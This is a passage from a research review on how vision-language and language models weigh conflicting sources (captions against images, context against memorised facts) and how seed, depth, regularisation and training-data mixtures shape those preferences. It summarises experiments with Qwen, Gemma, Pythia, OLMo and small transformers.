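On RealworldQA, Qwen3.5 again favours the text, even though it still weights images more heavily. With a weight ratio of 0.675, the text evidence has to be about 1.5 times as strong as the image evidence to have equal influence, and here it is 2.88 times as strong. So one model can favour different sources in different tasks without a large change in how it weights them.

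The average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the average image evidence for all four models on all three data sets. The materials partly explain this, since the text states an answer, while the model has to work one out from the image. A model may therefore show "blind faith in text" without giving text extra weight. Gemma3-4B, for example, leans towards text but weights the two sources about equally, with ratios from 0.96 to 1.27.

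Errors in reading the images also affect the evidence ratio. When Qwen3.5 saw only the image, it favoured the image's answer on 90% of the documents but only 80% of the RealworldQA scenes. In the remaining cases, the image evidence may favour the wrong answer, which lowers the average. The researchers did not exclude these cases, so in some of the conflicts where the model appeared to favour the text over the image, it had misread the image or the image was ambiguous.

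### Rival rules and new kinds of damage

Many formulas could fit these data if they had enough free parameters, so the researchers tested the rule on conditions they had not used to fit it. They fitted the weights on the 11 cells of the grid in which at most one source was damaged, then predicted the log-odds in the other 25 cells, where both were damaged, using conflicts left out of the fitting. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the joint log-odds that each rule accounts for, averaged over the three data sets.

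| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence without weights | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence with two weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Two weights and an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Two weights, free prior and constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

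The rule of following the more confident source did poorly, which is evidence that the models blend the two sources. Adding an interaction term, which lets the effect of the text depend on the strength of the image evidence, raised R² by at most 0.001. The independence assumption is therefore a good approximation here, even though the network can mix text and image at any layer. In a separate comparison that used the whole grid for fitting, a random forest, which can fit almost any pattern, improved on the two-weight rule by at most 0.015.

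The rule is less accurate for Gemma3, particularly on photographs and scenes. It also overstates the prior's influence for Qwen3.5. When the researchers fitted the prior's weight to the data, it was between 0.53 and 0.66 for Qwen3.5 and about 1 for the other three models.

Barua and colleagues also tested different kinds of damage. They blacked out a growing share of each image's pixels instead of blurring it, and had a language model rewrite the texts with weaker and weaker support for the answer instead of scrambling them. The first version of one text described the brand name "Rossignol" as clearly visible on a pair of skis, while the last described a skier on an icy slope and mentioned no brand. The weights from the blur and word-noise experiments predicted the new results almost as well as weights fitted to the new data, with R² at most 0.021 lower. Refitting changed the weight ratio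 by less than 10% in every case across seven models and three data sets, so the weights are not specific to blur.

These results describe the models' probabilities more directly than they describe written answers. The researchers also had the models reason about each conflict and then choose between the two answers. They dropped the 20% to 25% of cases in which the choice changed with the order of the options. In the rest, the choice matched the sign of the joint log-odds 75% to 82% of the time.

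### When the answer is a number

Reliability affects numerical estimates as well, but "weight" has a different meaning there. In Barua and colleagues' rule, a blurred image supplies weaker evidence and its weight stays the same. In an estimate of length or position, the weight on each source is its share in an average, and it should fall when the source becomes less reliable. The ideal share for the text is:

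text share = (1/text variance) / (1/text variance + 1/image variance)

If a model's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.05 when based on the text and 0.10 when based on the image, the text's share of the weight should be 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8. A bias is any consistent departure from this ideal.

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, gave nine models a text description and an image of the same line or maze. They did not deliberately make the two sources conflict. When they blurred the image, many models gave it less weight in judging the ratio of two lines. GPT-5 Mini, however, judged maze distances almost perfectly from the text alone but gave too much weight to the image when it had both. High accuracy with each source alone does not guarantee that a model will combine them well.

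Llama-4 Maverick's combined estimates were more accurate than the ideal weighted average of its separate estimates. A random forest also predicted the combined estimates better than any weighted average did, unlike in Barua and colleagues' tests. An additive rule may therefore suit some models and tasks better than others.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an experiment with real conflicts. Six models estimated the position of a marker on a ruler from a noisy image and a sentence giving a range. The two disagreed slightly, and the researchers varied how reliable each was. Every model gave the image more weight when an ideal observer would, but none adjusted as much as it should have. A slope of 1 would match the ideal observer's adjustment. Qwen3-VL-32B had a slope of 0.82, its smaller sibling Qwen3-VL-8B had a slope of 0.43, and Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal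 barely adjusted, with a slope of 0.11.

Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence, so an average weight of 0.3 on the image can mean that a model copied the text on most trials and read the image on the rest. This is compatible with the evidence for blending, because a model can blend the sources in its probabilities, giving 0.7 to the text's number and 0.3 to the image's, and still never write a number in between.

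### Relative uncertainty and the balance point

In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built MC², had already tried to separate which source a model prefers from how well it can read each one. They generated pictures of coloured shapes at 14 levels of difficulty, from one large shape to a small one among 70 others that partly hid it. The conflicting text came in three versions, of which the easiest named the colour and the hardest required outside knowledge, such as the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings.

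They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on one word and rises as the probability spreads out. The relative uncertainty of a conflict is:

relative uncertainty = 2 × (text entropy − image entropy) / (text entropy + image entropy)

With a text entropy of 0.5 and an image entropy of 1.0, the text's relative uncertainty is 2 × (−0.5)/1.5, or about −0.67, so the model is more certain about the text than the image. All six LLaVA and Qwen models followed the text steadily less often as its relative uncertainty rose.

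The models differed in their balance point, the relative uncertainty at which they followed text and image equally often. It was near or above zero for the LLaVA models and below zero for the Qwen models, which followed the image even when they were somewhat more certain about the text. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than its sibling Qwen2.5-VL, but Qwen2.5-VL had the lower balance point and so the stronger preference for images. Qwen2-VL's rate was higher because this set had more examples where it was more certain about the image than the text. Win rates would therefore have ranked the two models' preference for images in the wrong order.

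Near the balance point, the models also switched answers more often between layers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to see which answer was ahead in each layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the leading answer changed 1.43 times on average in conflicts near the balance point and 0.71 times in the others.

Entropy is a cruder measure than evidence strength. If a model splits its probability between red and orange for the color of a square, its entropy is high, even if it gives blue almost no probability. The image is then still strong evidence against a text that says "blue". The formula also treats entropies of 0.01 and 0.03 like entropies of 0.5 and 1.5, although the model has almost no uncertainty about either source in the first case.

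The balance point also moved considerably between data sets, according to the paper's appendix, so it is less stable than the name "inherent preference" suggests. Barua and colleagues' weight ratios varied too, from 1.06 to 1.45 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 0.56 to 0.68 for Qwen3.5-4B. Neither measure yet gives a single number that describes a model in every task.

### Captions that suggest the wrong word

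A text can mislead a model without stating anything false. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models fill in the blank in captions such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The wording suggests volleyball, but in the photograph the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball.

The study measures two properties of each caption. The linguistic prior compares the model's guess from the caption alone with the correct word:

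linguistic prior = P(guess) / [ P(guess) + P(correct word) ]

Cross-modal coverage is the share of relevant visual details that the caption mentions, as judged by human annotators. If it mentions four of five, coverage is 0.8.

Across 2,839 captions, all five models tested made more errors when the linguistic prior was stronger. Four made fewer errors when coverage was higher, while coverage had no clear effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Coverage depends only on the caption and the picture, so it can help explain why one conflict is harder than another but not why siblings differ on the same conflict. The linguistic prior differs between models. It is another form of the text-only log-odds from Barua and colleagues' method, with a value of 0.99 corresponding to log-odds of about 4.6. It therefore measures how strongly the words favour an answer, not how heavily the model weights them against the image.

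Fang and colleagues also looked at cases where the model correctly answered simple questions about the picture, such as whether the women were playing soccer. In these cases, accuracy was still 2 to 8 percentage points lower when the linguistic prior was at least 0.99. Some of these groups had only about 50 captions, so a few answers could account for much of the gap.

Rewording a caption could change the model's answer for the same picture. For a picture of a girl smelling a mushroom, changing "holding up to her __" to "holding in front of her __" cut the linguistic prior for "nose" from 0.998 to 0.148, and the model's answer changed from "nose" to "face". The researchers selected such pairs to show that the effect exists, so the pairs don't show how common it is. New wording can also change which word fits best, as it arguably does here.

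### Memory as the prior

Separating strength from weight is harder when one of the sources is memory, because researchers can remove a caption from the input but not a fact from the weights. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* made an early attempt in 2024 with two scores. The persuasion score measures how much a context changes the model's probabilities for all possible answers:

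persuasion = sum over answers of P(answer with context) × ln [ P(answer with context) / P(answer without context) ]

If a context moves a model from 90% Warsaw and 10% London to 20% Warsaw and 80% London, the persuasion score is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36. A context that doesn't change the probabilities scores zero. The susceptibility score of a question's subject, such as Poland, is the average persuasion score over many contexts.

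The study applied the scores to six Pythia models and 122 kinds of question, with 600 contexts for each kind. Half the subjects were real and half were invented. In Pythia-6.9B, real subjects were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds when the question was open, and for 61 when it was yes-or-no. The difference generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest model, which fits the earlier finding that models rely more on memory for frequently mentioned facts.

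The persuasion score measures the size of a change but not its direction. If a model starts at 50% Warsaw and 50% London, a context that raises London to 90% and one that raises Warsaw to 90% both score about 0.37. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposed a targeted score that also shows direction. In its simplest form, this is the change in the probability of one chosen answer, so with London as the target, the two contexts score +0.4 and −0.4. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, some false statements about official languages greatly raised the probability of the false answer without making it the model's most likely answer.

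A model can still have low susceptibility either because it has a strong memory of the subject or because it gives little weight to context. The invented subjects partly separate these explanations, because the model has almost no memory of them. If two siblings differed in susceptibility on invented subjects, the strength of their memories probably wouldn't be the reason.

In another experiment in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, models saw objects in the wrong colour, such as a purple banana, and the researchers faded the colour in steps. The question called the object either "the banana" or "the object". With a clear image, naming the object made the models 6% to 12% less likely to report the colour shown. By the fourth level of fading, the reduction was 10% to 36% in five of the six models. The additive rule predicts this pattern, since a fixed prior has more influence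 when the evidence is weak. But a numerical prediction based on each model's own prior failed a calibration check, so the results match the rule only in the direction of the effect.

### What sets the weights?

Barua and colleagues estimate the weights from behaviour, and their rule does not predict the weights from a model's training. The two Qwen models come from different generations and differ in image encoder, attention design and how they join images to text, so the gap between their weights could have many causes.

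Size alone does not explain the differences in weighting. In tests of larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had weight ratios of 0.97 to 1.03 and Qwen3.5-9B had ratios of 0.58 to 0.68. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is larger than Qwen3.5-4B but gives text relatively more weight. Size may matter within a generation, however. The ratio fell on all three data sets from Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 7B and from Gemma3-4B to 12B, but hardly changed between the two Qwen3.5 models. In the Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma3 families, then, larger models may follow images more because they weight images more heavily as well as read them better.

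Robot-control models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements, give some evidence about the effect of training data. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* tested OpenVLA-OFT by replacing the instruction with another that was possible in the same scene. In a set of tasks where only the instruction identified the goal, the robot followed the new instruction 97% of the time. In a set where the arrangement of objects had always revealed the goal during training, it did so at most 1% of the time. A model may learn to ignore a source that adds nothing to the others. But π0.5, a robot model with a different training recipe, still followed the new instruction 28% of the time on the second set, so redundancy in the data does not by itself determine how much weight a model gives a source.

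The researchers then tried to produce the effect deliberately. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on the first set of tasks with a coloured square in the corner of every training image, using a different colour for each task. The square made the instruction redundant, but when the two conflicted, the model still followed the instruction 92% of the time, against 93% for a version trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, the square hardly helped. According to the researchers, the model never learned to use the square because the base model could already use instructions, which were enough to fit the new data.

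## Same data, different networks: seed, depth and regularisation

The Pythia models gave different answers about capitals after training on the same corpus. But each size was trained only once, so the differences may have been due to chance. To separate chance from the effects of design, researchers train many small networks on identical data. In the clearest experiment of this kind, the networks choose between two rules instead of two sources. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Either of two rules gave the right answer for every training string. The researchers then tested the networks on strings where the two rules give different answers.

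### Two rules that fit the same brackets

The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n, the rules are:

counting: o(n) = c(n)

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

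The string `())(` has two opening and two closing brackets, so the counting rule accepts it. The nesting rule rejects it because the first three symbols include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket.

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules, like `(())`, and half satisfied neither, like `()))`. Every network correctly classified at least 99% of new strings of these kinds. The test set had 1,000 strings like `())(`, with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. A network accepts all of them if it follows the counting rule and rejects all of them if it follows the nesting rule.

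Li and colleagues trained networks with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They set weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step, to 0, 0.001 or 0.01. This gave 18 settings. For each setting, they trained 15 networks by combining five sets of random starting weights with three orders of the training data.

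### Effects of depth, weight decay and chance

The number of layers had a large effect on which rule a network followed, but the number of heads made no significant difference. Each row of the table covers 90 networks.

| Layers | Accepted every test string | Rejected at least 90% | Effect of weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0 | Towards counting |
| 2 | 0 | 15 | Towards nesting |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | Towards counting |

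No one-layer network learned the nesting rule, and all 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay followed the counting rule. All 30 two-layer networks with the strongest weight decay leaned towards nesting. The rule that regularisation favoured therefore changed with depth, although researchers often expect regularisation to favour the simpler solution.

Deeper networks also had more weights, from 53,000 with one layer to 153,000 with three, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of depth from that of size. But the two-layer networks favoured nesting more than the three-layer ones, so the tendency towards nesting does not simply increase with size.

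Chance also had a large effect. Some networks with the same settings and training data differed by more than 90 percentage points in the share of test strings they rejected, even though the only difference between them was their starting weights or the order of the data.

Eighteen of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay followed neither rule on the test strings. They accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. They can't have relied on this shortcut for ordinary strings, because it would have given the wrong answer for about half of the faulty ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut was left over from early training and that weight decay would have removed it. A language model might also settle source conflicts by a habit that has little effect when the sources agree, such as following the latest message.

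When Li and colleagues plotted the networks by their answers to the test strings, they saw three clusters: counting, nesting and the first-symbol shortcut. They conclude that a network either follows a rule or does not. This describes the one-layer networks well, but most of the deeper networks were in between. Of those 180 networks, only 28 rejected at least 90% of the test strings and about 20 rejected fewer than 10%. Only three of all 270 networks rejected every test string.

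### Predicting the rule from ordinary strings

Li and colleagues also tried to predict which rule a network would follow without using any strings on which the rules disagree. They measured how much attention each head gave each bracket from the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. In `())(`, only the third position breaks the nesting condition. Some heads consistently separated such positions from the others by giving them more or less attention. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both kinds of position.

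Among the two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the test strings. However, only 68% of the networks that rejected most of the test strings had such a head.

A network's settings predicted its behaviour better than its hierarchical attention heads did when the researchers had already seen other networks with the same settings. Depth, head count and weight decay were enough to rank a nesting network above a non-nesting one 95% of the time, compared with 85% using the heads. For a combination of depth and weight decay left out when fitting the predictor, the settings did little better than guessing, at 54%, while the heads reached 73%. Attention patterns are therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of networks with a new combination of settings.

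A head can predict a rule without carrying it out. When Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effect on the test strings depended on the type of head. Networks with heads that always attended most to the positions that broke the nesting condition rejected fewer test strings. Networks with heads that switched their attention between faulty and sound positions, depending on how the string ended, rejected more, so their attention patterns had been working against the nesting rule.

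This reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When they classified heads by behaviour on ordinary strings instead, as they had for the main predictions, removing the attention patterns tended to reduce nesting for both types of head. A quarter of the switching heads behaved differently on the two sets of strings. The effects of the "memory heads" in Gemma-2b could also reverse when a paragraph replaced a single false sentence.

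### English questions and mixed training data

The bracket experiment builds on an older test of how networks learn grammar. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, to turn statements into questions. Given "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", a hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, which gives the correct question, "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" A linear rule moves the first auxiliary instead, which gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" Both rules fitted all the training questions.

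McCoy and colleagues trained 100 networks of each design, including GRUs and LSTMs, two standard recurrent designs. With one kind of attention, the median GRU moved the main auxiliary in 78% of test sentences and the median LSTM in only 5%. A GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's memory has no such limit. Adding a limit to the LSTM raised its median to 43%, and removing the limit from the GRU lowered its median to 54%. These changes are direct evidence for an architectural cause, which comparisons of released models can't provide. Seed also affected the results. In one of the other designs, networks that differed only in seed had rates from 17% to 90%.

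Li and colleagues tested the same task on 79 six-layer transformers that differed essentially only in seed. All were perfect on ordinary sentences. In 59 of them, a head in the first three layers attended strongly to the main auxiliary just before the question began, and 76% of these mostly followed the hierarchical rule. The head is a fairly weak predictor, because the reported figures imply that about 53 of all 79 networks, or 67%, mostly followed that rule. Removing the head's attention pattern had almost no effect on the choice of rule.

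Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, had developed the training procedure for these networks and shown that the effect of the seed depends on the data. Their networks learned both to copy statements and to form questions, and the researchers changed only the statements. Some were centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the zebra sentence. In the others, any extra clause came at the end.

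Researchers trained networks with 50 random seeds on each mixture of centre-embedded and simpler statements. Without centre-embedded statements, none of the networks learned the hierarchical rule. With only centre-embedded statements, the networks strongly favoured that rule, but replacing 1% of the statements with simpler ones made it much less likely. When 10% were simpler, the runs that settled on a rule ended near either 0% or 100% hierarchical, depending on the seed.

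Other runs never settled. Qin and colleagues measured this instability as the average change in accuracy on the test questions between checkpoints 2,000 training steps apart. In some runs, accuracy on these questions swung widely while accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed steady. The rule such a network appears to follow may therefore depend on when training stops.

The variety of the statements also affected what the networks learned. When all the statements were centre-embedded but had fewer than five distinct grammatical structures, the networks memorised those structures. With between about 5 and 20 structures, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule. Differences between seeds are therefore most likely when the data support competing solutions, or when the data are too varied for the networks to memorise but not varied enough to learn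 a general rule from.

### Evidence from language models with several seeds

Seeds can also have large effects when researchers fine-tune a pretrained language model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the starting weights of the added classifier and the order of the examples. On an ordinary test, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that relies only on shared words will predict that it does. Models with nearly identical test scores can therefore behave very differently when a shortcut and the correct rule give different answers.

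Larger models may vary less between seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models trained with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomly reset the final attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models, using 80 seeds, and then trained them further. A tenth of the training data was multiple-choice questions. The 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups, one that scored near zero because it failed to use the answer format, and one that scored at or above the level of guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around or above that level, but they went through the data five times and the smaller models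 only twice. The larger models also split into two groups when the data contained fewer multiple-choice questions, so their size did not remove the effect of the seed.

No source-conflict test appears to compare seeds of the same language model. The closest study, *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024), used three of the MultiBERTs, a set of 25 BERT models pretrained with different seeds. In "The happy is dog", each word's position suggests one part of speech, while the model's memory of the word suggests another. Probes of internal values showed that the models relied more on memory and less on position as training went on. But the study averaged its results over the three seeds, so it is unclear whether the seeds differed.

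Other studies have compared seeds on related behaviour. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models use context to interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They repeated part of the analysis on every seed of the 14-million-parameter model, but their contexts clarify a word's meaning rather than contradict a stored fact. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared how models distribute attention over the tokens of a text. Agreement averaged 0.82 between Pythia models that differed only in seed and 0.97 between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. These figures are not directly comparable because the seed comparison used longer stretches of text.

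Seeds might also affect individual choices more than overall rates. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied 150 one-billion-parameter models and found that a model's data recipe strongly affected how often it refused requests, but its pretraining run affected which requests it refused far more than the recipe did. If trust orderings work the same way, two models that differ only in seed could follow captions equally often but in different conflicts, and their win rates would not reveal the difference.

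### From rules to sources

Choosing between rules is only analogous to choosing between sources. The bracket networks applied a rule to a single input, and nothing in their training data showed which rule was right. A caption and a photograph are separate inputs. Real training data may contain pairs that disagree, and a model can learn from them which source is more reliable. A model can also blend evidence from two sources, as the experiments with blurred images and scrambled texts showed.

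*Modality Competition* (2022) gives some theoretical reason to expect similar effects of chance. It analyses a simplified network that learns from two kinds of input together. For each class, one kind of input gains an early lead and dominates for the rest of training. The random starting weights help determine which one, and even an input with a much weaker signal has a small chance of dominating.

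To test this directly, researchers could train many copies of a small vision-language model on captions and images that always agree, changing only the seed, depth or weight decay. They would need to check that each copy can answer from either source alone before testing it on conflicts. If choosing a source works like choosing a rule, the copies should split into groups that follow the text and groups that follow the image. If seeds only slightly change how much weight a copy gives each source, the copies should vary around a common average.

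To test reliance on context versus memory without training new models, researchers could first run the capitals test on the ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models that van der Wal and colleagues released. Fouilhé and colleagues tested only the original model of this size, and the other nine would show how much its result depends on chance. Each model would also have to answer without the false statement, because a model this small may not know many of the capitals. Two of the ten runs had spikes in their training loss and unusual accuracy, so their results should be reported separately. The set does not include larger models, so it could not show whether chance explains why the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model relied on memory more than its larger siblings did.

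## Same network, different data: what the training mixture changes

Networks trained on identical data can learn different rules. Researchers have also kept the network the same and changed the data. They have done this thoroughly for conflicts between memory and context, but hardly at all for conflicts between text and images.

### Clustered and skewed data

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied why transformers learn to use examples in their input without explicit training to do so. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their number labels and then a ninth, whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the pairing. In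 "bursty" sequences, the ninth character appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could also copy its label from there.

One test used new characters with arbitrary labels, which the network could only get right by copying. Another used familiar characters that did not appear among the first eight, so the network had to rely on memory. A larger share of bursty sequences made the networks better at copying and worse at remembering. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. The networks with 1,600 characters were much slower to memorise the labels even after the same number of exposures to each character, so seeing each character less often does not explain their weaker memory.

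As long as all characters were equally common, no network did well on both tests. Chan and colleagues then made some characters much more common than others, following a Zipf distribution:

share of the character at rank r ∝ 1/r^α

The exponent α sets how skewed the data is. At 0, all characters are equally common. At 1, the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the most common one, and at 2 it appears a hundredth as often. The experiment has 12,800 classes, which the researchers made by rotating and flipping the characters. At an exponent of 0, any ten classes supply 0.08% of the data. At 1, the ten most common supply about 29%, and at 3, the top three supply 97%.

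When the exponent was about 1, the networks memorised the ten most common characters and could still copy labels for new ones. Word frequencies in natural languages have roughly the same exponent, but Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may differ under other training conditions.

Architecture mattered too. The researchers replaced the transformer with a simple recurrent network or an LSTM of the same depth, width and parameter count. No recurrent network did better than chance at copying, even after a broad search over training settings. The recurrent networks were also worse than the transformer at remembering labels, so they had not simply specialised in memory.

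These tests measure two abilities, not which source a model trusts more. Chan and colleagues did put memory in conflict with context by giving familiar characters new labels. But they compared only the scores of the two labels shown in the sequence, so the memorised label was almost never an available answer.

In 2024, Anand and colleagues trained small models on an artificial language and tested them on conflicts between a word's position and the model's memory of it, as in "The happy is dog", where an adjective is in the noun's position. Skewed word frequencies made the models rely on memory for common words and on position for rare ones. The models used position only if some words in the training data could be either a noun or an adjective, which made memory an imperfect guide.

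Their study revised the earlier account in two ways. First, a model can use context with familiar words and still fail with new ones. Models soon lost the ability to handle words with random internal codes, and at an exponent of 1.5 they also failed on rare words. Second, the training procedure can produce both abilities without a carefully chosen exponent. The researchers erased the models' word codes every 1,000 steps early in training, then trained the models normally. At every exponent tested from 1 upwards, the models memorised common words and used position for rare and new ones. The method also worked on a version of Chan and colleagues' task with an exponent of 3. Two siblings trained on the same data could therefore differ because their training procedures differed.

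### Fictional biographies

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, brought this approach closer to ordinary language modelling. They invented 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major, and wrote short biographies of them in varied wording. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch to predict the next token of these texts. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 200 people in three ways:

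- The model had to state a fact about a person from training, with no biography in the prompt. This tests memory.
- The model had to answer about a person it had never seen, from a prompt with that person's biography and two others. This tests the use of context.
- The model had to answer about a person from training after reading a biography with false values. This tests which source it follows.

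The test questions and biographies used wording that did not appear in training, so the model could not succeed by reciting a memorised sentence.

In the first comparison, the researchers varied whether each document repeated its facts. When each document described a person only once, the model learned to recall facts but not to use a biography in the prompt. It learned both skills when each document held two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order.

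Next-token prediction explains the difference. When a document first gives Anna's birth city, nothing earlier in the document reveals it, so the model can predict it only from memory. At the second mention, the model can also copy the city from the earlier paragraph. This lowers its error, so training strengthens copying. With three people in the document, the model has to find the right person's city rather than repeat the last one it read. Copying also developed before recall, probably because one copying method works for everyone, while recall requires learning each person's facts separately.

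Memorizing the facts well was not enough to make this model answer from memory. Without a biography in the prompt, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.998, but when the context contradicted the memorized facts, it always followed the context.

### Why a few errors change the ordering

Kim and colleagues next replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the values in a document's leading paragraph with random ones and left the later paragraph correct. The models still preferred context at first, but switched to memory as their recall improved. An error rate of 1% was enough to cause the switch.

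Even a few errors in the earlier paragraph can make recalling an answer better than copying it. Training penalises a model by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave the correct token. If the earlier paragraph is wrong 1% of the time, a model that only copies does best by giving the copied answer a probability of about 0.99. Its average penalty is then at least −0.99 × ln(0.99) − 0.01 × ln(0.01), or 0.056. A model that always recalls the answer with a probability of 0.997, the average in the 1% experiment, has a penalty of only 0.003. Copying gives the lower penalty early in training, when recall is poor, but recall gives the lower penalty later. Without errors, copying is always right, so switching to recall would not lower the penalty.

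In both experiments, the models moved away from the source that was sometimes wrong in training. That source was memory in Anand and colleagues' experiment, where the models learned to use context, and context in this one, where they learned to use memory.

The errors also made the models worse at using biographies of people they had never seen, for whom they could not rely on memory. Their attention moved from the facts in the biography to the person's name in the question. Kim and colleagues suggest that once the models could recall everyone in the training data, they rarely needed to copy, so the parts of the network that did the copying decayed.

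### Why skewed frequencies keep both abilities

If some people are rarely mentioned, the model can't memorise everyone well and still needs to copy. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a Zipf exponent of 1. Among 50,000 people, this gives the most common 5% about 74% of all mentions and the least common 5% less than half a per cent. The table shows how often the models, at the end of training, correctly used a biography of an unseen person.

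| Values replaced | All people equally common (%) | Zipf exponent of 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5 | 84.0 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 14.1 | 57.4 |

When the context conflicted with its memory, the model now preferred memory for the most common 5% of people but still followed the context for the least common 5%, sometimes even when it could recall the fact on its own. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern with capitals in Pythia, and here the researchers produced it by changing the data.

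Skew alone, without errors, did not produce this pattern. The next table covers conflicts about common people in two models trained on skewed data. Kim and colleagues also multiplied the output of the attention heads that contributed most to using context by the factor in each row. The row for 1 shows the unaltered models.

| Context heads multiplied by | No errors: memory (%) | No errors: context (%) | 1% errors: memory (%) | 1% errors: context (%) |
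|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.0 | 7.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 42.8 | 40.0 | 98.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 19.5 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 81.8 | 74.8 | 17.5 |

A 1% error rate in the training data raised the use of memory from 19.5% to 97.0% in the same architecture. It also changed the effect of doubling the context heads, since the model trained with that error rate still relied mostly on memory afterward. Someone comparing attention heads in two sibling models could find this difference and wrongly attribute it to architecture.

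With an exponent of 0.5, the ability to use context declined during training, and with an exponent of 2, recall never developed because most people appeared too rarely. The balance also depends on the amount of data. With 100,000 or 200,000 people instead of the original 50,000, recall again failed to develop and the model relied on context. A smaller network trained on 50,000 people might behave the same way, which would fit the tendency of small Pythia models to follow context.

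Kim and colleagues suggest that developers who remove repetition and balance their data too aggressively may weaken a model's ability to handle conflicts. They did not test this on a real corpus. The errors in their data were random values in the leading paragraph, whereas errors on the web often recur across many pages. They do not report how much the results vary between seeds.

### The same sequence in Pythia and OLMo

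Kim and colleagues looked for the same sequence in real language models by testing checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. They used real capitals to test memory, 100 invented country–capital pairs to test the use of context, and false capitals for real countries to create conflicts.

Pythia-6.9B learned to use context before it could reliably recall capitals. It first followed the false capitals in its context and later shifted to memory, but it remained good at using the invented pairs. OLMo-7B developed similarly. All the Pythia sizes tested, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, moved first towards context and then back towards memory, and the larger ones ended up relying on memory more.

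This agreement is weaker evidence than the biographies, because nobody changed Pythia's training data to see whether the sequence would disappear. The final rates also depend on the test. Kim and colleagues found that the fully trained Pythia-6.9B gave the memorised capital 86.8% of the time and the false one 5.3%. In Fouilhé and colleagues' test without filler, the same model preferred the false capital 54% of the time. The two groups used different prompts and scored the answers differently. Kim and colleagues looked for the capital anywhere in the first 64 generated tokens, while Fouilhé and colleagues compared probabilities.

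### Changing the ordering after pretraining

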